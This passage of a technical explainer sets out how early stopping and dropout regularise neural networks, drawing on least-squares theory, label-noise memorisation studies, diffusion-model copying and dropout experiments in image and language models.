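| Tabular, accuracy | 12.5% | 10.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | 31.2% | 17.1% | 33.5% | 43.4% |
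| Images, accuracy | 18.3% | 1.8% | 18.3% | 3.0% |

On the tabular data, accuracy, the target metric, was better than the loss for picking a checkpoint from a finished run but worse for deciding when to stop. This is probably because accuracy changes in jumps. The smallest data set left about 135 validation examples, so accuracy could change only in steps of about 0.7 points. Accuracy can easily stay level for 20 epochs while the loss is still improving, and a patience of 20 epochs is short in a run of up to 20,000.

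On images, cross-entropy was a poor guide either way. A few confident mistakes can raise the loss without changing the accuracy. C-Loss, a validation loss with an upper limit for each example, had a shortfall of only 1.6% on these networks, probably because a few confident mistakes can't dominate it.

No measure was best in every case, and Apicella and colleagues suggest studying rules that use one measure to decide when to stop and another to pick the checkpoint. They tested only one patience value and no Transformers. Part of each shortfall is unavoidable, since nobody knows the best test epoch in advance.

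### What stopping does in least squares

For a linear model with squared loss, you can work out exactly what early stopping does. The loss is a bowl, and along each of its perpendicular directions it has the form ½λ(w − w*)², where λ is the curvature and w* is the value that fits the training data best. With infinitely small steps from w = 0, the weight changes at the rate λ(w* − w), so at time t it is

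w(t) = (1 − e^(−tλ))·w*

Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Ridge regression, which minimises the loss plus a penalty ½μw², has the solution w = λ/(λ + μ)·w*. Both methods learn a fraction of w*, and the fraction is larger where the curvature is larger. If you set μ = 1/t, the fractions are similar. For t = 10 they are:

| Curvature λ | Early stopping, 1 − e^(−tλ) | Ridge regression, λ/(λ + 1/t) |
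|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

Early stopping helps because noise in the data affects the best-fitting weights most in the flat directions. If the noise in the desired outputs has variance σ² and there are n examples, the best-fitting value w* has variance σ²/(nλ). With σ² = 1 and n = 100, that is 0.01 for λ = 1 and 1 for λ = 0.01. Suppose the true weight is 0.5 in both directions. The expected squared error of the two weights together is 0.50 at the start, 0.22 at t = 10, 0.21 at t = 22 and 0.44 at t = 100, and it approaches 1.01 if training never stops. The global minimiser of the training loss therefore has about twice the expected error of the untrained weights.

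Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that the error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with μ = 1/t, for every t, every set of inputs and every true weight vector. With x = tλ, early stopping leaves a fraction e^(−x) of the true weight unlearned, which is never more than the 1/(1 + x) that ridge leaves. Early stopping learns a fraction 1 − e^(−x) of the noise and ridge learns x/(1 + x), so early stopping learns at most 1.2985 times as much. The error is squared, which gives the factor of 1.69. The same bound holds for errors on the training inputs. For new inputs, they proved it only on average over true weights that point in random directions.

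### Stopping or a penalty?

The gap is smaller if you tune both early stopping and ridge regression as well as possible. Ali and colleagues showed that, averaged over random true weights, the lowest error from early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times the lowest error from ridge regression. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the ratio was 1.004.

However, Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, proved that gradient descent without a penalty never matches the best ridge regression, except in degenerate cases. Judging from the table, this seems to be because the two methods shrink the directions by different fractions, and no single stopping time makes those fractions equal for several different curvatures at once.

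They also added a penalty to the loss and ran gradient descent on the sum. If the penalty is at least as strong as the best one for ridge regression, the error on new examples falls at every step, so the only reason to stop early is to save time. With exactly the best strength, the error approaches that of the best ridge regression. They show how to estimate this strength from the training data with less computation than cross-validation, which trains the model repeatedly on different parts of the data.

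These results assume the true weights have no preferred direction, and they fail if, for example, the true weights line up with the direction of highest curvature. In the simulation by Ali and colleagues, the penalty's advantage over early stopping was only 0.4%, so its main practical benefit is probably that it avoids having to choose when to stop training.

*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) extends the comparison to steps of finite size and changing learning rates. The stopped weights always exactly solve a ridge problem with a separate penalty for each direction. For infinitely small steps, this penalty is λ/(e^(tλ) − 1). At t = 10, it is 0.095 for λ = 0.01, close to the uniform 0.1 of ridge regression, but only 0.00005 for λ = 1. The paper also proves that early stopping helps under many common learning-rate schedules,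 whatever the distribution of the inputs, but not under some others.

The link between early stopping and a penalty is looser outside least squares, but it still exists. For any smooth convex loss, *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds in which the sum of the learning rates so far acts like the inverse of a ridge penalty. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves that sum, and so the strength of the regularisation in these bounds, unchanged.

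### Classification

With cross-entropy, the case for stopping can be stronger, because the weights may grow forever. In the one-weight model of the first section, the weight soon grew past the value with the lowest true risk. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that the same thing happens in a much larger class of problems.

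One study looked at linear classifiers with more weights than examples. Each label is drawn at random, with a probability given by a logistic function of the input, so no classifier can predict the labels perfectly. A linear classifier with this many weights can still fit every training label. As gradient descent continues, the expected log loss on new data goes to infinity, and the predicted probabilities stay wrong by a fixed amount, however many examples there are.

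If you stop training at the right time, the true risk approaches its lowest possible value as the number of examples grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. The right time is roughly when the training loss has fallen to the loss of the true weights on the same examples. Any further drop comes from fitting noise. Nobody knows the true weights, so Wu and colleagues describe their theorem as a guarantee for a well-tuned stopping time, not as a usable rule.

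The error rate depends only on the direction of the weights, so their growth alone can't raise it. But for one class of problems, Wu and colleagues proved that every classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error rate of at least a constant divided by √(ln n), where n is the number of examples. In this class, the label depends on only a few of the input directions, and the number of directions grows slightly faster than n. Halving this lower bound from its value at 1,000 examples takes 10¹² examples. Early stopping needs only a polynomial number of examples to reach a given excess error.

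This result covers a particular family of noisy problems, so it doesn't contradict proofs that maximum-margin classifiers predict well in other settings. When the labels have no noise, earlier bounds for early stopping show no such benefit. Wu and colleagues also compared the stopped weights with those from a ridge penalty of matching strength. The angle between the two weight vectors is never more than 45 degrees, and the stopped vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the ridge vector.

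### When weights multiply each other

In a network with more than one layer, early stopping need not resemble a ridge penalty. Suppose you write a weight as w = u² and train u with the loss ½(w − w*)². The weight then changes at the rate 4w(w* − w), so it grows slowly at first, and faster if w* is large. Suppose two weights start at one millionth, one for a real effect with w* = 1 and the other for a noisy effect with w* = 0.1. At t = 10, the first weight is 1.00 and the second is 0.00005. The second reaches half its final value only at about t = 29. Stopping at t = 10 therefore keeps the large weight at full size and leaves the small one near zero. In the linear model with curvature 1, both would be fully learned by then.

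Li, Hegde and colleagues (2021) proved this effect in *Implicit Sparse Regularization* for noisy data and for any power uᴺ with N of 2 or more, where N plays the role of depth. If only a few of the true weights are non-zero and the inputs are nearly uncorrelated, gradient descent from a small enough start will, for a period, estimate the true weights about as accurately as any method could. Stopping during this period is essential because the weights later begin to fit the noise. Larger values of N make the period longer and allow larger starting weights.

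### Shared patterns first, exceptions later

The usual argument for early stopping is that deep networks learn what examples have in common before they memorise individual labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trace this observation to a 2017 study by Arpit and colleagues.

A simple example shows how a network could learn common patterns before it memorizes wrong labels. Suppose 90 of 100 similar photographs have the label "cat" and ten have the wrong label "dog". On the features that all 100 share, the gradients from the ten wrong labels only cancel those from ten of the right ones, so the network learns to associate the shared features with cats. To fit a wrong label, it has to use details found only in that photograph, which contributes just 1% of the average gradient. Early stopping helps if it ends training after the network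 has learned the shared pattern but before it has fitted the wrong labels.

In practice the test error doesn't always have a single low point, though. In epoch-wise double descent, it falls, rises, and then falls again as training continues. The least-squares model can reproduce this. Suppose there are ten directions with curvature 1 and one with curvature 0.01. Ignoring the ten fast directions costs 1 in total, and so does ignoring the slow one. Learning a direction completely adds an error of 0.1 from noise. The excess error on new inputs is then

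e^(−2t) + (1 − e^(−t))² + e^(−0.02t) + 0.1·(1 − e^(−0.01t))²

The excess error starts at 2.00, falls to 1.49 at t = 0.7, rises to 1.89 at t = 5, then falls to 1.18 at t = 100 and 1.10 at t = 1,000. The fast directions overfit before the slow one has learned anything. An early stopping rule with short patience would stop near t = 0.7 and keep a model whose excess error is about a third higher than at t = 1,000.

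Grokking is a more extreme case, in which a network's test accuracy improves only long after its training accuracy becomes almost perfect. The standard examples are tasks without label noise that the network can represent exactly. A validation measure may not improve for most of such a run, so a patience rule would stop training before the network generalised. Sonthalia and colleagues note that linear models can also show grokking.

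Both effects make it risky to treat the first rise in validation loss as final. Neither shows whether stopping helps once a network has memorised wrong labels, the case where people most expect it to help.

### Deep networks that memorise random labels without harm

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested that case. They trained a network on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with their true labels, and 1,400 automobiles, each randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". The network could fit the automobile labels, 20% of the set, only by memorising them. To track memorisation, they measured the share of automobiles for which the network still failed to predict the assigned label. They also measured its error on 2,000 new cats and dogs.

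They compared six kinds of model. The simplest was a convolutional network whose filters stayed at their random starting values, so only the output layer learned. The others were fully trained convolutional networks with two, four and six layers and two residual networks, nominally 16 and 28 layers deep. They built each with about 1, 10 and 100 trained weights per image, or roughly 7,000, 70,000 and 700,000 weights. The fully trained networks ran for 1,500 epochs with squared loss, SGD with momentum and a constant learning rate, without data augmentation or a weight penalty. Each curve averages about 30 runs.

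The model with fixed filters and the smaller or shallower networks had errors on new cats and dogs that fell at first and then rose as the models fitted the automobiles, consistent with the usual argument. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had memorised every automobile, and it hardly rose after that, so stopping early would not have improved them noticeably.

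Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then varied the conditions:

- With cross-entropy, random crops and flips, and a learning rate that rose and then fell, five architectures of about 2.7 million weights each reached a level test error and stayed there, most of them for 2,000 epochs.
- When they put the random labels on cats and dogs instead of automobiles, the larger deep networks again did best after memorising them. Some architectures trained with squared loss still got visibly worse afterwards.
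- Large deep networks lost little from their best result with a halved learning rate, larger batches, SGD without momentum, or Adam.
- With random labels on anything from 10% to 80% of the images, a 16-layer residual network memorised them all and ended close to its lowest error.

Random labels still did harm in the last experiment, and stopping early didn't undo it. Where the test error settled varied a lot with the share of random labels, partly because a larger share leaves fewer correct examples to learn from.

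The networks had also not reached a global minimum of the squared loss. They classified every automobile according to its label, but their training loss was still positive and mostly still falling after 1,500 epochs. The study reports error rates, not the test loss. In the cross-entropy runs, the scores kept growing after the networks had memorised every label, so the predicted probabilities could have become worse, as in the theorem of Wu and colleagues.

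### A theory with three regimes

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed an exactly solvable model to find out whether complete memorisation can ever be the best end point for training. The model's inputs are random points on a sphere. A fraction 1 − ε of the labels follows a shared linear rule, and the rest are coin flips.

The learner is a kernel predictor, which outputs a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and each training input. Training changes only the weights. A very wide network whose features barely change, as in the proofs of the fourth section, behaves the same way. When there are many examples and each input has many coordinates, the similarity splits into two parts. One is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs and lets the predictor learn the shared rule. The other is an extra similarity that each example has only to itself. It lets the predictor fit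 a random label without changing its output on new inputs, like the narrow spike in the fourth section.

Let b be the strength of the self-similarity divided by that of the rule part. After complete training, the predictor has zero training loss. On new inputs, it uses a fraction s/(s + b) of a direction with eigenvalue s, which is exactly the ridge formula with a penalty of b. So the kernel has a penalty built in, even though nobody added one to the loss. The best value is

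b* = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1

which is 0.94 for 10% random labels, 1.45 for 20% and 5.28 for 50%. There are three cases:

| Built-in penalty | Error on new inputs during training | Best time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| b below b* | Falls, then rises | Before interpolation |
| b equal to b* | Falls to the end, and ends lower than any other kernel at any time | Never |
| b above b* | Falls to the end, but ends higher than at b* | Never |

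Early stopping adds regularisation, so it helps only when the built-in penalty is too weak. Whether it helps depends on the share of random labels but not on the number of examples. For a kernel with b = 1.89, stopping helps only if more than 26% of the labels are random, and even then the calculated gain is a few tenths of a percentage point. When b is too small, adding a ridge penalty of the right strength makes up the difference exactly, but stopping at the best time does not, in line with the result of Stark and Steinberger.

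Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also applied kernels to real CIFAR-10 images, again with random labels on about 20% of the training set. Some kernels needed early stopping and others hardly did, but those that hardly needed it were not always the most accurate.

The theory shows that interpolating noisy labels can beat every stopping time, but it does not explain the deep networks. It assumes fixed features, whereas deep networks learn theirs, and nobody has shown that these learned features amount to a built-in penalty of about the right size. It also assumes that the shared rule has no special alignment with the main directions of the inputs, which may be false for photographs. Earlier analyses of shallow networks that do learn features found instead that fitting the noisy labels eventually does harm, and the experiments found the same for shallow networks. It remains unclear what depth and size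 change.

### Diffusion models: the optimum as a copying machine

For image generators, reaching the global minimum of the training loss would be a clear failure. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, the program adds random noise to each image, and the network predicts what was added. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

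Given a noisy image, the exact minimiser of this loss computes how likely each training image is to have produced it. When little noise is left, the most likely source is almost always the nearest training image. A generator that reached the minimum would therefore reproduce only its training images, unless the training set were astronomically large.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues studied when this copying starts in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025). They trained a network with about 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces, and generated 10,000 images at many points during training. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

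Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. The model began copying its training images later, after roughly 300 steps per image, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. Stopping between these two points gives a model that generates good new faces, and the window between them grows linearly with the number of training images. By these figures, there would be no such window with about 330 images or fewer.

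Bonnaire and colleagues found that the time at which copying starts was proportional to the number of training images even when they used all the images at every step. Each image then appeared equally often whatever the size of the set, so the later start in larger sets can't be explained by the network seeing each image less often. They explain the delay by the shape of the function the network has to learn. The minimiser has a smooth part, which is close to the ideal denoiser for faces in general, and a jagged part, which depends on the particular training images. Networks learn smooth functions first. In a simplified model with fixed random features, they calculated the learning times exactly, and each is the inverse of an eigenvalue, as in the least-squares formula 1 − e^(−tλ).

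In networks of 1 to 16 million weights, doubling the width halved both the training time needed to produce good images and the time before copying began, so the ratio between the two changed little. With enough training images for a given network, copying never starts, because the network is too small to represent the jagged function that copying requires.

The test loss started to rise before copies appeared, so monitoring a validation loss would have given some warning. But the experiment used small greyscale images of one kind of subject, and the figure of 300 steps per image is specific to that set-up. Bonnaire and colleagues also cite studies in which large commercial image generators reproduced some of their training images, so ordinary training doesn't always stop inside the window.

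## What does dropout do to the optimum?

Unlike early stopping, dropout changes the loss that the algorithm works on, so even a run of unlimited length heads for different weights.

At each training step, and separately for each example, dropout keeps each unit in a layer with probability q and sets the outputs of the others to zero. It then divides the kept outputs by q, so that every unit's average output stays the same. Suppose four units output 2, 4, 1 and 3, and q is 0.5. If the random choice, called a mask, keeps the first and third units, the next layer receives 4, 0, 2 and 0. These add up to 6 instead of 10, but the average sum over all sixteen masks is 10. The gradient comes from the masked network, so the weights of a dropped unit don't learn from that example. After training, the network uses every unit without rescaling.

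People usually quote the drop rate, 1 − q. A dropout of 0.1 means that q is 0.9.

### The original motives

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout to reduce overfitting. They wanted to prevent co-adaptation, where a unit is useful only in combination with particular other units. Such combinations can fit the training examples well but fail on new ones. Dropout randomly removes units during training, so each unit has to learn something that helps alongside many different sets of other units. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to succeed than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts.

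The other motive for dropout was to average the predictions of many networks, which usually lowers the error but takes a lot of computation if the networks are trained separately. A layer of N units has 2ᴺ possible masks, so dropout trains a huge collection of smaller networks that share weights. The full network approximates the average of their predictions with much less computation. With one hidden layer and a softmax output, it gives exactly the geometric mean of the predictions of all 2ᴺ masked networks, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

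On a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, dropout at a rate of 0.5 in one layer cut the error of Hinton and colleagues' network from 48.6% to 42.4%. Srivastava and colleagues later used dropout to train a network with more than 65 million weights on the 60,000 MNIST digits, and got a test error of 0.95% without early stopping. They also capped the size of each unit's incoming weights, so the result isn't due to dropout alone.

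### A penalty nobody wrote down

In a linear model with squared loss, you can calculate what dropout does to the optimum. Let h = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d, with dropout on the inputs. The mask multiplies each input by 1/q with probability q and by 0 otherwise. This multiplier has mean 1 and variance (1 − q)/q. The masked prediction therefore has mean h, and its variance is (1 − q)/q times the sum of the squared terms. Since the average squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance,

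average over masks of (masked h − y)² = (h − y)² + ((1 − q)/q)·(x₁²w₁² + … + x_d²w_d²)

The last term is a penalty on the squared weights. Its factor (1 − q)/q is 1 for a drop rate of 0.5 and 0.11 for a drop rate of 0.1.

With one input x = 1, one target y = 1 and q = 0.5, the best weight without dropout is w = 1, which gives a loss of zero. With dropout the model outputs 2w half of the time and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is (w − 1)² + w². At w = 1 the masked model outputs 2 or 0, so it is wrong by 1 every time. The average loss is lowest at w = 0.5, where the loss with the mask off is 0.25. An optimiser that finds the global minimum of the dropout objective therefore misses the global minimum of the training loss, and more training doesn't help.

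The example also shows why training curves can be misleading. At w = 0.5, the average loss is 0.5 with the mask on and 0.25 with it off. Many programs report training loss with the masks on and validation loss with them off, so the validation loss can be lower.

Redundant inputs shrink the gap between the unmasked output and the target. Suppose the model has d inputs, all equal to 1, and the target is still 1. The best weights are then all equal, and the unmasked output is d/(d + 1) for q = 0.5.

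| Identical inputs | Unmasked output at the dropout optimum | Training loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.0083 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

With 100 copies, losing a random half changes the output only a little, so the penalty is small, but it never disappears. *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* (Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) proved that the dropout optimum of a linear model shrinks the predictions towards zero even if there are more weights than examples. A linear model that could interpolate its data therefore doesn't do so under dropout.

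### How it differs from a weight penalty

The dropout penalty is like the ridge regression penalty, except that it multiplies each squared weight by the average squared size of its feature. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013), by Wager, Wang and Liang, describes this as ridge regression after rescaling every feature to the same size.

The difference matters for rare features, such as a word that occurs in 1% of documents. Suppose a model's only feature is 1 when the word occurs and 0 otherwise, and the weight that fits the data is 1. Dropout with q = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.5, the same as for a feature that is always present, because the penalty applies only to documents that contain the word. An ordinary penalty of w² also gives 0.5 for a feature that is always present, but about 0.01 for this one. Wager and colleagues therefore argue that dropout should beat a weight penalty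 in classification when rare features are highly informative.

With the log loss, the two penalties differ more. The loss of the one-weight model in the first section, log(1 + e^(−w)), has no minimum. Dropout with q = 0.5 turns it into

½·log(1 + e^(−2w)) + ½·log 2

which also falls forever as w grows, towards 0.347. The amount that dropout adds to the loss is 0 at w = 0, 0.10 at w = 1 and 0.34 at w = 5, and it never exceeds 0.347. A penalty on the squared weight would have created a minimum. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, worked out for linear classifiers when the dropout objective has a unique minimiser and when the penalty stays bounded. They also found that the penalty need not be convex, although the whole objective is. The one-weight penalty is an example, since it rises and then levels off.

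Dropout does limit the weights if some mask gives an example the wrong label, because larger weights then raise the loss.

### Noise that a perfect fit does not remove

Ordinary gradient noise disappears at weights that fit every example, as the third section showed. Dropout adds noise that can persist at those weights, because weights that fit an example under one mask usually don't fit it under another.

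The model with a single weight is an exception. At w = 0.5 the output is exactly right when the mask keeps the input, and there is no gradient when the mask drops it. Two inputs are enough to bring out the noise. Take the earlier example with input (1, 1) and target 2, and the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². With q = 0.5 the dropout optimum is w₁ = w₂ = 0.67. There the four masks give these gradients:

| Inputs kept | Output | Gradient |
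|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.67 | (1.33, 1.33) |
| First only | 1.33 | (−1.33, 0) |
| Second only | 1.33 | (0, −1.33) |
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) |

The gradients average to zero, but most individual ones are not zero, so at a constant learning rate each weight keeps fluctuating around 0.67. The standard deviation is about 0.18 at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 0.05 at 0.01. There is only one training example, so none of this fluctuation comes from batch sampling.

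Clara and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the data, this leftover variance persists at any fixed learning rate if every feature overlaps with at least one other. The average of the weights over the run still converges to the dropout optimum. They also studied a variant that computes the gradient with all the features and then updates a random subset of the weights. If no feature is a combination of the others, this variant converges to the ordinary least-squares solution, with no penalty and no leftover noise. So the regularisation comes from masking features in the prediction, not from skipping updates at random.

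Dropout also weakens path dependence. In the two-input example, plain gradient descent never changes w₁ − w₂, but dropout shrinks this difference on average by a fraction η(1 − q)/q per step, where η is the learning rate and q is the probability of keeping an input. With a drop rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the average difference halves about every 620 steps.

*Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) proves a version of this for deep networks, with small Gaussian noise in place of on-off masks. In the limit of small noise and small steps, the weights move along the set of exact fits in the direction that lowers the dropout penalty. Adding random batches doesn't change this motion. At a drop rate of 0.5 the noise is large, and the penalty moves the weights away from the exact fits.

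### Separating the penalty from the noise

In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) tested whether real networks benefit from the change in the average loss, which they call the explicit effect, or from the noise in the updates, which they call the implicit effect. To weaken only the noise, they averaged the loss over k masks for each example instead of using one. This leaves the objective unchanged and divides the variance of the dropout noise by k.

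They trained LSTMs, an older kind of language model, on the Penn Treebank, a collection of about 890,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and on the larger WikiText-2. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy per token, so lower is better. Validation perplexity got clearly worse as k increased, whereas k would have made no difference if only the objective mattered. A network with k = 32 still overfitted less than one without dropout.

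To check that the missing noise was responsible, they restored it by computing gradients under two more independent masks and adding a scaled copy of their difference to the update. The difference averages zero, so adding it doesn't change the objective, and the scaling restores the original variance. Performance returned to that of ordinary dropout.

They then derived a formula for each effect, to replace dropout without masks. The penalty formula approximates how much small random changes to the hidden units raise the loss. For each unit, it multiplies the unit's squared output by the network's squared sensitivity to that unit, which gives x²w² in the linear model. With cross-entropy, it also weights each possible next word by p(1 − p), where p is the word's predicted probability, so a word with a probability of 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one with 0.01 or 0.99. The noise formula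 produces random updates that average zero.

| Regulariser, Penn Treebank | Best validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | about 120 |
| Tuned penalty on the squared weights | 112.0 |
| Derived dropout penalty alone | 84.5 |
| Derived penalty and derived noise | 73.0 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.8 |

So the penalty accounted for most of the improvement here, and the noise accounted for the rest. The weighting by p(1 − p) was essential. When Wei and colleagues gave every word equal weight, the best perplexity was 108.8, hardly better than with an ordinary weight penalty. The derived formulas make each step about three times slower, so they are mainly useful for explaining dropout.

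The noise helped less with more data. On the full WikiText-103 (103 million tokens), a Transformer-XL reached a perplexity of 29.45 without regularisation and 23.39 with ordinary dropout, which uses one mask per example. With two and four masks it reached 23.13 and 23.14, so reducing the noise did no harm. On a fifth of the data, four masks were slightly worse than one, at 47.40 against 46.05.

### Units that line up

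In *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) studied the kind of solution that dropout leads to. Their theory covers squared loss and dropout on the last hidden layer only. In this setting, dropout adds ((1 − q)/q) times the sum of the units' squared contributions to the output to the average loss, as in the linear model. Zhang and Xu call this penalty implicit because nobody writes it into the loss, whereas Wei and colleagues call it explicit.

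The penalty is smaller when units do the same thing. Suppose two units together must produce the outputs 2 and 4 on two training examples. If one unit handles each example, the squared contributions add up to 2² + 4² = 20. If each unit produces 1 and 2, the sum is 10. With ten units that each produce a tenth of the output, the sum is 2. In a ReLU network whose units are on for both examples, units with the same pattern of contributions have incoming weights that point in the same direction. Zhang and Xu call this alignment condensation. A layer whose units are all aligned can compute no more than a single unit could, so condensation makes a wide network behave like a narrower one.

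They proved part of this for ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and a linear term. If such a network fits the data exactly, but its curve switches between bending upwards and downwards more often than the data requires, then some tiny change to the weights lowers the penalty while keeping the fit exact. The same is true if two units that face the same way have their kinks at different places between the same two interior training points.

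In their experiments, the weights of a network with 1,000 hyperbolic-tangent units condensed onto a few directions with dropout but stayed close to their random starting values without it. SGD with batches of two examples didn't produce condensation either, so noise alone is not enough. In another run, they fitted the data without dropout and then switched it on, and the weights moved from the minimum they had reached to a condensed solution. They also trained a network of 1,000 units to imitate one with two units and six weights. It generalised well from just over six examples with dropout, but badly without it.

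They also report that dropout finds flatter minima. Flatness is weak evidence when the regularisers differ (see the sixth section), so the test accuracies are more informative. With dropout, the test accuracy of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 rose from 34.1% to 54.7%, although the network with dropout did not reach zero training error. The test accuracy of a fully connected network on MNIST, where both versions had a training loss close to zero, rose only from 98.1% to 98.7%.

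To compare the penalty with the effect of finite steps, they trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images with either dropout or the penalty added explicitly to the loss. Both methods reached more than 88% test accuracy, compared with 79% for the plain loss. The term for finite steps, which has the same form as the gradient penalty that Geiping and colleagues added to full-batch training, improved accuracy only marginally. Wei and colleagues put more emphasis on noise, which they found mattered on the Penn Treebank. The two studies used different tasks and learning rates, and a small learning rate weakens any effect of update noise.

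### Dropout at the start of training

If dropout moves the optimum, it should raise the final training loss. It does when it stays on for the whole run. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, found the opposite when they switched it off after the first 50 epochs. They trained image classifiers with 5 to 20 million weights on ImageNet, which are small networks for that data set. The table gives the test accuracy, with the final training loss in brackets. (The losses are high partly because the training recipe blends pairs of images and their labels.)

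| Network | No dropout | Dropout of 0.1 throughout | Early dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.9% (3.443) | 67.9% (3.885) | 74.3% (3.394) |
| Mixer-S | 71.0% (3.635) | 67.1% (4.058) | 71.3% (3.591) |
| Swin-F | 74.3% (3.411) | 71.6% (3.717) | 74.7% (3.378) |

When early dropout ends, training returns to the original loss, so the dropout penalty no longer holds the weights away from the minimum. The weights have still taken a different path. During the first 50 epochs the training loss was higher than without dropout, and when dropout ended it fell steeply to below the level of the ordinary run.

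Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the direction of the early gradients. For roughly the first 1,000 steps, dropout made gradients from different batches point in more similar directions and brought them closer to the gradient over the whole training set. After that, dropout made them less accurate. A masked network gives a biased estimate of the full network's gradient, but early in training the estimate varied so much less that it was more accurate overall. They measured this effect, but nobody has proved that it must happen. Two checks support their explanation. Early dropout stopped helping at a batch size of 8,192, where batch gradients are already accurate, and it didn't help ViT-B, a larger network that overfits.

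The gains are small, 0.3 to 0.4 points for dropout in the table, but larger than the typical standard deviation of 0.14 points between runs.

For networks that overfit, the same group tried the reverse, leaving regularisation off for the first 50 epochs. They used stochastic depth, a relative of dropout that skips whole blocks of layers at random. ViT-B reached 77.0% accuracy without stochastic depth, 81.6% with it throughout, and 82.3% with the late start. Its training loss was 2.255 without stochastic depth and 2.817 with it throughout, so the network with the much higher training loss was 4.6 points more accurate.

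### Language models that see each text once

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested dropout on language models that go through their training text once. They trained BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, on 10 billion tokens of web text. They also trained Pythia, which predicts the next token, on the Pile, in versions with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. They used drop rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and in some Pythia runs they applied dropout only for the first 35% of training.

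They measured four things:

- the loss on held-out text
- BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one (Pythia only)
- accuracy in answering questions about a passage, after fine-tuning on SQuAD (BERT only)
- accuracy in judging whether one sentence follows from another, after fine-tuning on MNLI (BERT only)

Models without dropout did best on all four evaluations, though only marginally on MNLI. In a separate comparison on the larger Pythia model, a drop rate of 0.15 hurt performance less than 0.3. Early dropout was also worse than no dropout.

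The penalty explains why dropout throughout the run should hurt. In a single pass over the data, almost every example is new, so dropout has little memorisation to prevent, but the penalty still pulls the weights away from the lowest loss. The failure of early dropout is harder to explain, because the penalty is gone by the end of the run. The Pythia runs used batches of 32 sequences or fewer, and with gradients that noisy, early dropout should help if the explanation by Liu, Xu and colleagues is right. But they also found that results depend strongly on the drop rate, and Liu, Bauer and Manning tried few settings.

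Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024), in *STLM Engineering Report*, tested dropout in language models of about 50 million weights. On OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, they report a held-out perplexity of 2.29 without dropout and 2.34 with a constant rate of 0.1. Lowering the rate gradually from 0.1 to zero over the first 5,000 steps gave 2.26, but ending early dropout abruptly gave 2.33. Liu, Bauer and Manning also ended it abruptly. On images, however, Liu, Xu and colleagues found that a constant early rate worked about as well as a falling one, so the schedule may not fully explain the difference. Hillier and colleagues call the gain relatively weak.

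They also report that dropout made batch gradients less consistent throughout training, which contradicts the proposed mechanism. But their printed formula averages the cosine between pairs of gradients. If this is cosine similarity, higher values mean more consistent gradients, and the result supports the mechanism.

Liu, Bauer and Manning also tried to change individual facts in their trained BERT models. One editing method, MEND, succeeded more often on models trained without dropout, while another, ReFT, did equally well with and without dropout. The researchers suggest that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, which an editing method has to find and change. This explanation fits the linear model, where dropout spreads the output over as many inputs as it can, but they didn't look for the copies directly.

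### Where dropout is still useful

Dropout rates have fallen as training sets have grown. Hinton and colleagues used 0.5, GPT-2 and BERT were trained with 0.1, and Llama 2 was trained with none. Liu, Xu and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. The best rate for ViT-B was 0.15, and the best rate fell to zero when the network was small enough or the training set large enough.

Dropout remains useful when a model sees the same examples many times. Liu, Bauer and Manning advise against it in single-epoch pre-training, but still used a rate of 0.1 when fine-tuning for two epochs on SQuAD and 0.15 for three epochs on MNLI. Hillier and colleagues found that a constant rate of 0.1 lowered perplexity from 2.26 to 1.88 on Simple English Wikipedia, a much smaller collection.

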